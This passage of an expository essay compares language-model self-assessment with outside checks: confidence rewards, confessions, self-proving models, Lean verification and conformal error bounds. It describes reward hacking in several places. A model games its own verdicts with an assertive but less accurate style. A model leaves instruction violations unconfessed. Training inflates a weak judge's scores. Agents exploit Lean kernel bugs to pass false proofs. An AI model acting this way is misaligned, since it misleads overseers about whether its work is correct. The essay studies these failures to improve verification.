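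Other proper scoring rules do not always work as well when combined with a reward for correctness. With the logarithmic score, which penalises a confident error without limit, the expected reward is $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is negative for every $p$ between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence gets a reward of zero, which is better than the expected reward for an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success.

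The reward $R$ is also related to the threshold rule. The 2026 article uses an equivalent version of that rule, in which a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores $t$ and a wrong answer scores 0. Suppose a test draws $t$ uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and the model answers whenever its confidence $q$ is above $t$. Its average score is $q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q^2)$ if its answer is right and $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-q^2)$ if it is wrong. In both cases this equals $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}R$, so maximizing the expected reward is equivalent to maximizing the expected score averaged over all thresholds.

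To test the method, Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. It learned to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level. They trained a second copy with a reward for correctness alone.

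| | Before reward training | Correctness only | Correctness and Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, training task | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Calibration error, training task | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| AUROC, training task | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy, six other tasks | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Calibration error, six other tasks | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| AUROC, six other tasks | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

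The middle column looks like the results of a model that states nearly 100% confidence every time, so its calibration error on the training task fell only because it got more answers right. The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and made the stated confidence informative.

The comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because nobody had trained the second copy to state its confidence. A separate model trained to judge that copy's answers did nearly as well on the training task, with a calibration error of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66, but its AUROC fell to 0.58 on the other tasks. The reward mattered more than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the method's calibration error on the training task rose from 0.03 to 0.09, whereas asking the second copy to analyse its uncertainty lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

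The average calibration error on other tasks, 0.21, is still high. On new kinds of question, the model's confidence levels for contradictory answers added up to more than 100%. If a trained model's confidence on unfamiliar questions follows how consistent its outputs are, as Yax and colleagues found, a better reward on familiar questions may not be enough to fix these problems.

After training on maths with the combined reward, the model had an AUROC of 0.67 on maths problems, compared with 0.78 for the separate judge. Showing the model 500 examples of uncertainty analysis before the maths training raised its AUROC to 0.78 as well, but its accuracy on other subjects fell from 47.8% before any of this training to 43.8%.

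### Training that changes the ability it measures

That loss of accuracy is a general difficulty, because if training makes a model worse at solving problems, its initially correct predictions about what it can solve become wrong. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) studied this in six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The models had to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system.

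The researchers had each model attempt every problem five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one attempt was right, and a multiple-choice science question if at least three were. They then trained the models to predict these labels, either by imitation or by rewarding each correct prediction. Finally, they had the trained models attempt the problems again and compared the predictions with the new results.

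Models that learned to output only the label kept, on average, 34% of their original performance in maths and 20% in science. A plausible reason is that they had learned to reply with a single decision instead of working through a problem. Models that learned to imitate explanations along with the labels kept 83% to 91%, and models trained with rewards kept about 100% in both subjects.

Reward training usually gave the best predictions too. The study scores predictions with macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each of the two decisions and averages the results, so always choosing the more common decision doesn't earn a high score. For the Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, reward training raised the maths score from 0.51 to 0.80. That was slightly better than measuring agreement among five complete answers (0.78), and reward training used only about 151 tokens per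 question. Its advantage was smaller for larger models, and in science the 14-billion-parameter model did better with imitated explanations (0.61) than with reward training (0.57).

A model can attempt about the right number of problems and still misjudge which ones it can solve. After imitating a stronger model's explanations, the same 4-billion-parameter model chose to solve 82.4% of the maths problems itself, and it could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. With reward training, 87.8% were correct.

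Developers can also leave the solver unchanged and train only a probe or a small set of added parameters. This avoids nearly all of the loss, but the predictions were less accurate than with reward training. In maths, a problem can be labelled "solvable" even if the model usually fails at it. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 67% chance of at least one success in five, so correctly deciding to solve a problem doesn't mean that its next answer will probably be right.

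### Learning to predict a judge's scores

All these methods need questions with known answers. For open-ended requests, developers often use another model's ratings instead. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict how GPT-5.4 would rate its replies from 0 to 9 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

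The Self-Evaluation Elicitation method alternates between two steps. In the first, the model answers, predicts the ratings GPT-5.4 will give its answer, and is rewarded for high ratings and accurate predictions. In the second, it learns the actual ratings of those answers but isn't trained directly on the answers. Repeating the steps matters because the first one changes the model's answers, so older ratings no longer describe what it writes.

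The model could already predict the ratings better than chance when given a few examples, and training on 160 examples improved its predictions further. Its agreement with the judge, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.52 to 0.61 on one set of requests and from 0.70 to 0.75 on another. An adapted version of Damani and colleagues' method used about 31 times as many examples and reached 0.55 and 0.72, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model mostly had this ability before training.

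But a model that agrees with a judge can still be wrong. Only one of the five ratings concerns correctness, and that rating is GPT-5.4's opinion. A model that perfectly predicted a judge as lenient as those Jain and colleagues tested would approve the same errors. The improvement persisted with judges not used in training, which makes it less likely that the model had learned one judge's quirks. However, different judges also share mistakes.

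### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method for a different kind of self-assessment, in which a model reports whether its answer followed instructions. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking answered, researchers prompted it to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it had followed each one, and report any uncertainties. A separate model rewarded this confession only for honesty, and admitting a violation could not lower the reward for the answer.

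In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but the counts were wrong. It then said in its confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, so the share of violations left unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in 10% of them.

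Most of the missed violations happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. This is a serious limit for judging truth, because a model that treats a false statement as true would not report it as an error.

### When a model's own verdicts are its reward

Letting a model reward itself by judging its own answers would remove the need for an answer key or another model. But training could then reinforce any answer the model judges correct, including wrong ones.

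Suppose the earlier model, which is right 60% of the time and accepts 64% of its own answers, can also answer in a more assertive style. In that style it is right only 30% of the time, but it accepts 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Training the model on its own verdicts would favour the assertive style, so its self-assessed score would rise from 64% to 90% while its accuracy fell from 60% to 30%.

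The judge can drift as well, because the same parameters produce both the answers and the verdicts. If the verdict "correct" is always rewarded, the easiest way for the model to get more reward is to give that verdict every time. Using a fixed copy of the model as the judge keeps the judge from drifting, but the answers can still drift towards wrong answers that the copy accepts.

OpenAI observed the first kind of drift when it deliberately trained a model on rewards from a weaker judge. During training, that judge's scores for the model's answers rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. The weak judge also rewarded the confessions, but these became more accurate, until they covered nearly all of the model's violations.

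According to OpenAI, admitting a violation was the easiest way to earn the confession reward, since an honest account is usually easier to write than a coherent invented one. The approach depends on keeping this reward separate from the reward for the answer. If admitting a violation reduced the answer's reward, the model could earn more by hiding it. The approach also depends on honesty being easier than deception, which may not hold for every task or for more capable models.

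A model's self-judgement is safer for choosing among its answers when that judgement was trained using independent grading. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times, then took a vote weighted by the confidence it stated in each answer. This was more accurate than an ordinary majority vote. It was also more accurate than picking the single most confident answer, because one wrong answer with too much confidence is more likely to decide the result under that method.

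## What can outside checks guarantee that self-assessment cannot?

An outside check can limit the chance of accepting a wrong answer from any system, including a faulty program or a model trained to deceive, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier. Self-assessment can't offer this guarantee, because a system that gets an answer wrong may also misjudge it.

### Checking each output instead of the program

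Testing a program on many inputs proves nothing about the next input, and proving that the whole program is correct is hard. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, proposed something in between, a checker that runs alongside the program and examines each output. Suppose a program $P$ is meant to compute a function $f$, and the user chooses a small error probability $\delta$. For every input $x$, the checker must meet two conditions:

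1. If $P$ is right on all inputs, the checker accepts $P(x)$ with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.
2. If $P(x)$ is wrong, the checker rejects it with a probability of at least $1 - \delta$.

If $P(x)$ is right but $P$ is wrong on some other input, the checker may either accept the output or report a bug. The checker must also use less computation than the program, so it can't be a second copy of the program with the same mistakes.

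Rūsiņš Freivalds described the standard example in the 1970s. A program claims that the product of two $n \times n$ matrices $A$ and $B$ is $C$. Multiplying $A$ and $B$ again by the school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Freivalds' test instead draws a vector $r$ whose entries are 0 or 1 with equal probability and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications. If $C$ is right, the two results always agree.

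Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the last entry of $C$ should be 50. For $r = (0, 1)$, $A(Br)$ is $(22, 50)$ and $Cr$ is $(22, 51)$, so the test exposes the error. The vector $(1, 1)$ exposes it too, but $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ do not.

The test misses a wrong product with a probability of at most one half. To see why, let $D = AB - C$. If $C$ is wrong, $D$ has some nonzero entry $D_{ij}$. If the other entries of $r$ stay fixed, changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the $i$-th entry of $Dr$ by $D_{ij}$, so that entry can be zero for at most one of the two values. Twenty tests with new random vectors all miss the error with a probability of at most $2^{-20}$, which is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the twenty tests take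 less than 1% of the multiplications that the school method needs.

Unlike repeated checks by the same language model, these twenty tests are independent, because the checker draws a new vector each time. The checker has to draw the vectors after it receives $C$, because a program designed to cheat, with advance access to the vector $(1, 0)$, could pass by getting only the first column of $C$ right.

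A checker can also question the program about other inputs. Suppose a program claims that two networks $G$ and $H$ are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick one of them, renames its points at random, and asks the program whether the result is the same network as $G$. If $G$ and $H$ really differ, a correct program's reply always matches the coin. If they are the same, the renamed copy carries no information about the coin, so the reply matches it only half the time. The evidence comes from comparing the program's replies with a coin toss it can't see, and asking a language model "Are you sure?" involves no such comparison.

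### Models that prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum apply interactive proofs to trained models. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover before accepting or rejecting a claim. The model gives an answer and must then convince a fixed verifier $V$ that the answer is right.

The verifier is sound if no prover can make it accept a wrong answer except with a small probability $s$. (This is a property of a verifier, unlike the soundness of a formal system.) The model's success is a separate matter:

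$$\Pr[V \text{ accepts } y] \le s \quad \text{for every question, every wrong answer } y \text{ and every model},$$

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[V \text{ accepts the model's answer to } x] \ge \beta.$$

The first line is a theorem about the verifier. The second is an average over questions from a source $\mu$, and training can raise $\beta$.

One of their examples is the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 252 and 198, the model answers 18 and also gives the numbers 4 and −5. The verifier checks that 18 divides both 252 and 198 and that $4 \times 252 - 5 \times 198 = 18$. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 divides the left-hand side, so it also divides 18 and cannot be larger. A wrong answer of 36 fails because it does not divide 198, and 9 fails because every sum of multiples of 252 and 198 is a multiple of 18. The verifier never accepts a wrong answer in this example, so $s$ is zero.

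Amit and colleagues trained small models on this task. A model trained only to give answers was almost always right but could not prove it. One trained on examples of accepted proofs convinced the verifier about 60% of the time, and adding intermediate steps to the examples raised this to about 96%. The remaining answers may also have been right, but a user would have had to discard them.

Training can reward a model whenever an outside verifier accepts its answer. Unlike the model's own verdicts, a sound verifier almost never rewards an answer that is persuasive but wrong.

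The main limit is that somebody has to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers, and studies trained verifiers instead. These could cover more tasks, but the guarantee is only as good as what the verifier has learned. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), the verifier is a person who questions a model and may make mistakes. An earlier version of that theory assumed an ideal verifier and independent rounds of questioning. Neither assumption is safe for people, since someone who has believed a misleading argument once may well believe it again.

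Other researchers have written verifiers for particular tasks. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) develops them for calculations with matrices, and *iSMC* (2026) builds them into a model checker, a program that tests whether a design has a required property. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes doubly efficient interactive proofs for AI safety. In such proofs, the prover does little more work than it would need to find the answer, and the verifier does far less.

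### What Lean checks

A verifier can check nearly any mathematical theorem, provided that somebody writes the proof in full detail. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on it and were "99%" sure it was correct, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*. The remaining doubt led Hales to begin a computer-checked version, which he finished in 2014.

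In Lean, a programming language for such proofs, a large program called the elaborator translates what a person or a model writes into a minimal formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks every step of the result against fixed rules. An error in the elaborator or in the model can produce a bad proof, but the kernel should reject it, so users need to trust only the kernel.

Lean's website claims that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". This is too strong, because the kernel establishes only that a formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explains how to interpret such a check, especially when an AI system wrote the code. His four questions are:

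1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

A person has to answer the first question, since no program can tell what the author meant. A small slip can change the meaning. For example, Lean defines $2 - 3$ as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it would in a textbook.

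The fourth question became urgent in 2026. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very good at finding weaknesses in software, including Lean's kernel. He published reports on kernel soundness bugs twice that August. According to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean*, one bug that summer briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. Training a model to get proofs past the kernel rewards it for finding such bugs, so even a bug that no human author would run into can matter.

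Lean's developers responded by adding four more kernels, so that users can check each proof several times. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and also proved it consistent by showing that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that the set theory is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some such assumption unavoidable. But the proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche, which are more likely than an inconsistency in the set theory. De Moura notes that the compiler could still have bugs, so the developers also made a version in another programming language, where the same bug is unlikely to occur.

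### Seven hundred manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts in October 2026 shows what these checks can do when answers arrive faster than people can read them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the three withdrawals, none of which involved a Lean proof, to a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The model had not prevented the error from reaching publication, and accounts differ on who found it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

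Expert review is slow. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts connected to his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half of the results that lack a Lean proof.

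A manuscript can come with Lean code that doesn't verify its main theorem. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard estimates that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code (13%), the code does not state the manuscript's main theorem. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the manuscript. OpenAI never claimed that the code always states the main theorem. In November, Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet systematically run the tests needed to interpret the code in the release.

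Two of OpenAI's other results raise similar problems. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, does not match the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. If he is right, the code proves the theorem but does not verify the argument in the paper.

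In the second case, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the released code proves only a weak kind of existence. The official description of the prize problem excludes this kind unless the proof also establishes further properties. The paper's objection is that the theorem the kernel checked is weaker than the one OpenAI advertised, not that the kernel checked it incorrectly.

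A proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 fared much better. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found it with Claude and released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. Xataka goes through Buzzard's questions for this proof. The statement is a one-line definition that was already in Lean's public library, so Alpöge could not have adjusted it to suit his proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. A separate tool confirmed that the file proves that statement, and all the kernels accepted the proof. Readers have to understand the statement but not the proof, so the proof's length doesn't much affect whether they can trust it.

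Passing a kernel's check also doesn't make a result new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Most of what people ask language models has no formal proof.

### Turning confidence into a bound on error

For questions without proofs, people can mark a sample of a model's answers and use these outside marks to limit its average error. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, does this with any confidence score, however poor, including the model's own.

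For multiple-choice questions, the method returns a set of options instead of a single one. To make the set contain the right option at least 90% of the time, using 99 marked questions:

1. For each marked question, calculate $s_i = 1 - c_i$, where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in the right option.
2. Sort these scores and take the 90th smallest, $\hat{s}$.
3. For a new question, return every option whose confidence is at least $1 - \hat{s}$.

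If $\hat{s}$ is 0.93, the set includes every option with a confidence of at least 7%. When four options have confidences of 80%, 12%, 5% and 3%, the set contains the first two.

The proof assumes only that the new question comes from the same source as the marked ones, so that any order of the 100 questions is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the set contains the right option. In general, for $n$ marked questions and an error rate of $\alpha$, the cutoff is the score with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.

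The same argument works for abstention. Suppose people have marked 999 of a model's answers, and the goal is to give wrong answers to at most 5% of future questions. The system can meet this goal by answering only when its confidence is higher than it was for the 50th most confident wrong answer in the marked set. A new question then gets a wrong answer only if that answer ranks among the 50 most confident mistakes in the combined set of 1,000, which has a probability of at most 5%. If the marked answers contain fewer than 50 mistakes, the system can answer everything.

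This bound doesn't require calibrated confidence, but a system can answer fewer questions if its confidence score is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose systems A and B are both wrong 20% of the time. A gives every answer the same confidence, so it could at best answer a random quarter of the questions. B could answer the 70% of questions on which it is more confident and be wrong on only about 2% of all questions.

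The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If it answers 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, 12.5% of its answers are wrong. To limit the error rate among the answers themselves, a tester can set a threshold in advance and check a random sample of the answers that score above it. If all 300 answers in a sample are right, the error rate is probably below 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce a sample with no mistakes less than 5% of the time. A tester who tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best results needs a stricter calculation, because the best of many results tends to overstate accuracy, just as the best-rated of several answers tends to be overrated.

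Both bounds are averages. A system that gives wrong answers to 1% of easy questions and 9% of hard ones meets a 5% limit if the two kinds are equally common, but a user who asks only hard questions gets wrong answers 9% of the time. Freivalds' test, in contrast, has the same error limit for every pair of matrices.

The bounds also fail when the questions change, and the calculation would not show it. Only newly marked answers can restore the guarantee. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) compares detecting false output with recognising inputs unlike the training data. Recognising such inputs could warn users that a bound no longer applies.

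### Why the marks must include errors

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that in most cases it is impossible to train a detector of hallucinations, defined as outputs that are not among the correct statements, on correct statements alone. Such training would be easier, since encyclopedias and textbooks contain plenty of correct statements.

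Karbasi and colleagues assume that the set $K$ of correct statements is one of a known list of candidate sets. The detector receives the members of $K$ one at a time, and every member appears eventually. After each example, it gives a verdict on whether the language model ever produces anything outside $K$. It succeeds if its verdicts are right from some point on. Karbasi and colleagues show that a successful detector exists exactly when $K$ itself can be identified from examples, an old problem that is unsolvable for most lists of candidates.

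To see the difficulty, suppose the statements are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and $K$ is either the set of all numbers or $\{1, \dots, n\}$ for some $n$. The language model produces every number, so it hallucinates unless $K$ contains them all.

1. Show the detector the number 1 again and again. As $K$ could be $\{1\}$, it must eventually reply that the model hallucinates.
2. Then show it 2, 3, 4 and so on. As $K$ could contain all numbers, it must eventually reply that the model does not hallucinate. Suppose this happens at 50.
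3. Now repeat the numbers 1 to 50. As $K$ could be $\{1, \dots, 50\}$, it must change its verdict again.
4. Continue in the same way forever.

Every number eventually appears, so $K$ contains them all and the model never hallucinates. But the detector has wrongly reported hallucinations infinitely many times. From correct examples alone, it can't distinguish a false statement from a true one it hasn't seen yet.

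Labelled errors remove the problem. If $K$ is $\{1, \dots, 50\}$, the detector eventually sees 51 labelled "false", which settles its verdict. Karbasi and colleagues prove that detection is possible for every list of candidates when the detector gets labelled examples of both true and false statements. The detector can pick the first candidate on the list that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate ahead of $K$ eventually conflicts with a label, so the detector settles on $K$.

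The theorem describes behavior in the limit and doesn't specify how many labels would be enough. It also doesn't restrict verifiers that follow rules instead of learning from examples. Freivalds' test needs no examples of wrong products, because the definition of multiplication determines which products are wrong.

### How the checks compare

| Check | Guarantee | Tasks | What the user must trust |
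|---|---|---|---|
| Freivalds' test, 20 rounds | A wrong product passes less than once in a million times | Products of matrices | The checker's program and its random numbers |
| Self-proving model | A small, known chance of accepting any wrong answer | Problems for which someone has written a sound verifier | The verifier |
| Lean proof | The statement follows from the axioms | Statements that people can formalise and prove | The kernel, the axioms and the translation into Lean |
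| Conformal set or threshold | A limit on average error | Any questions whose answers people can mark | The marks, and that new questions resemble the marked ones |

Only the last of these would work for the question about the third US president. Looking up the answer is also an outside check, but then we have to trust the reference work instead. The stronger guarantees are possible where "correct" is defined exactly enough for a program to test. This is true of much of mathematics and some programming, but not of medical advice or the summary of a long report.

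Self-assessment remains useful even with a sound verifier, which rejects wrong answers but doesn't produce right ones. Writing a proof that the verifier will accept can take a lot of work, and a system that can tell which of its attempts are promising wastes less of it. If the system misjudges an attempt, it may waste time or discard a right answer, but the verifier will still reject wrong ones.
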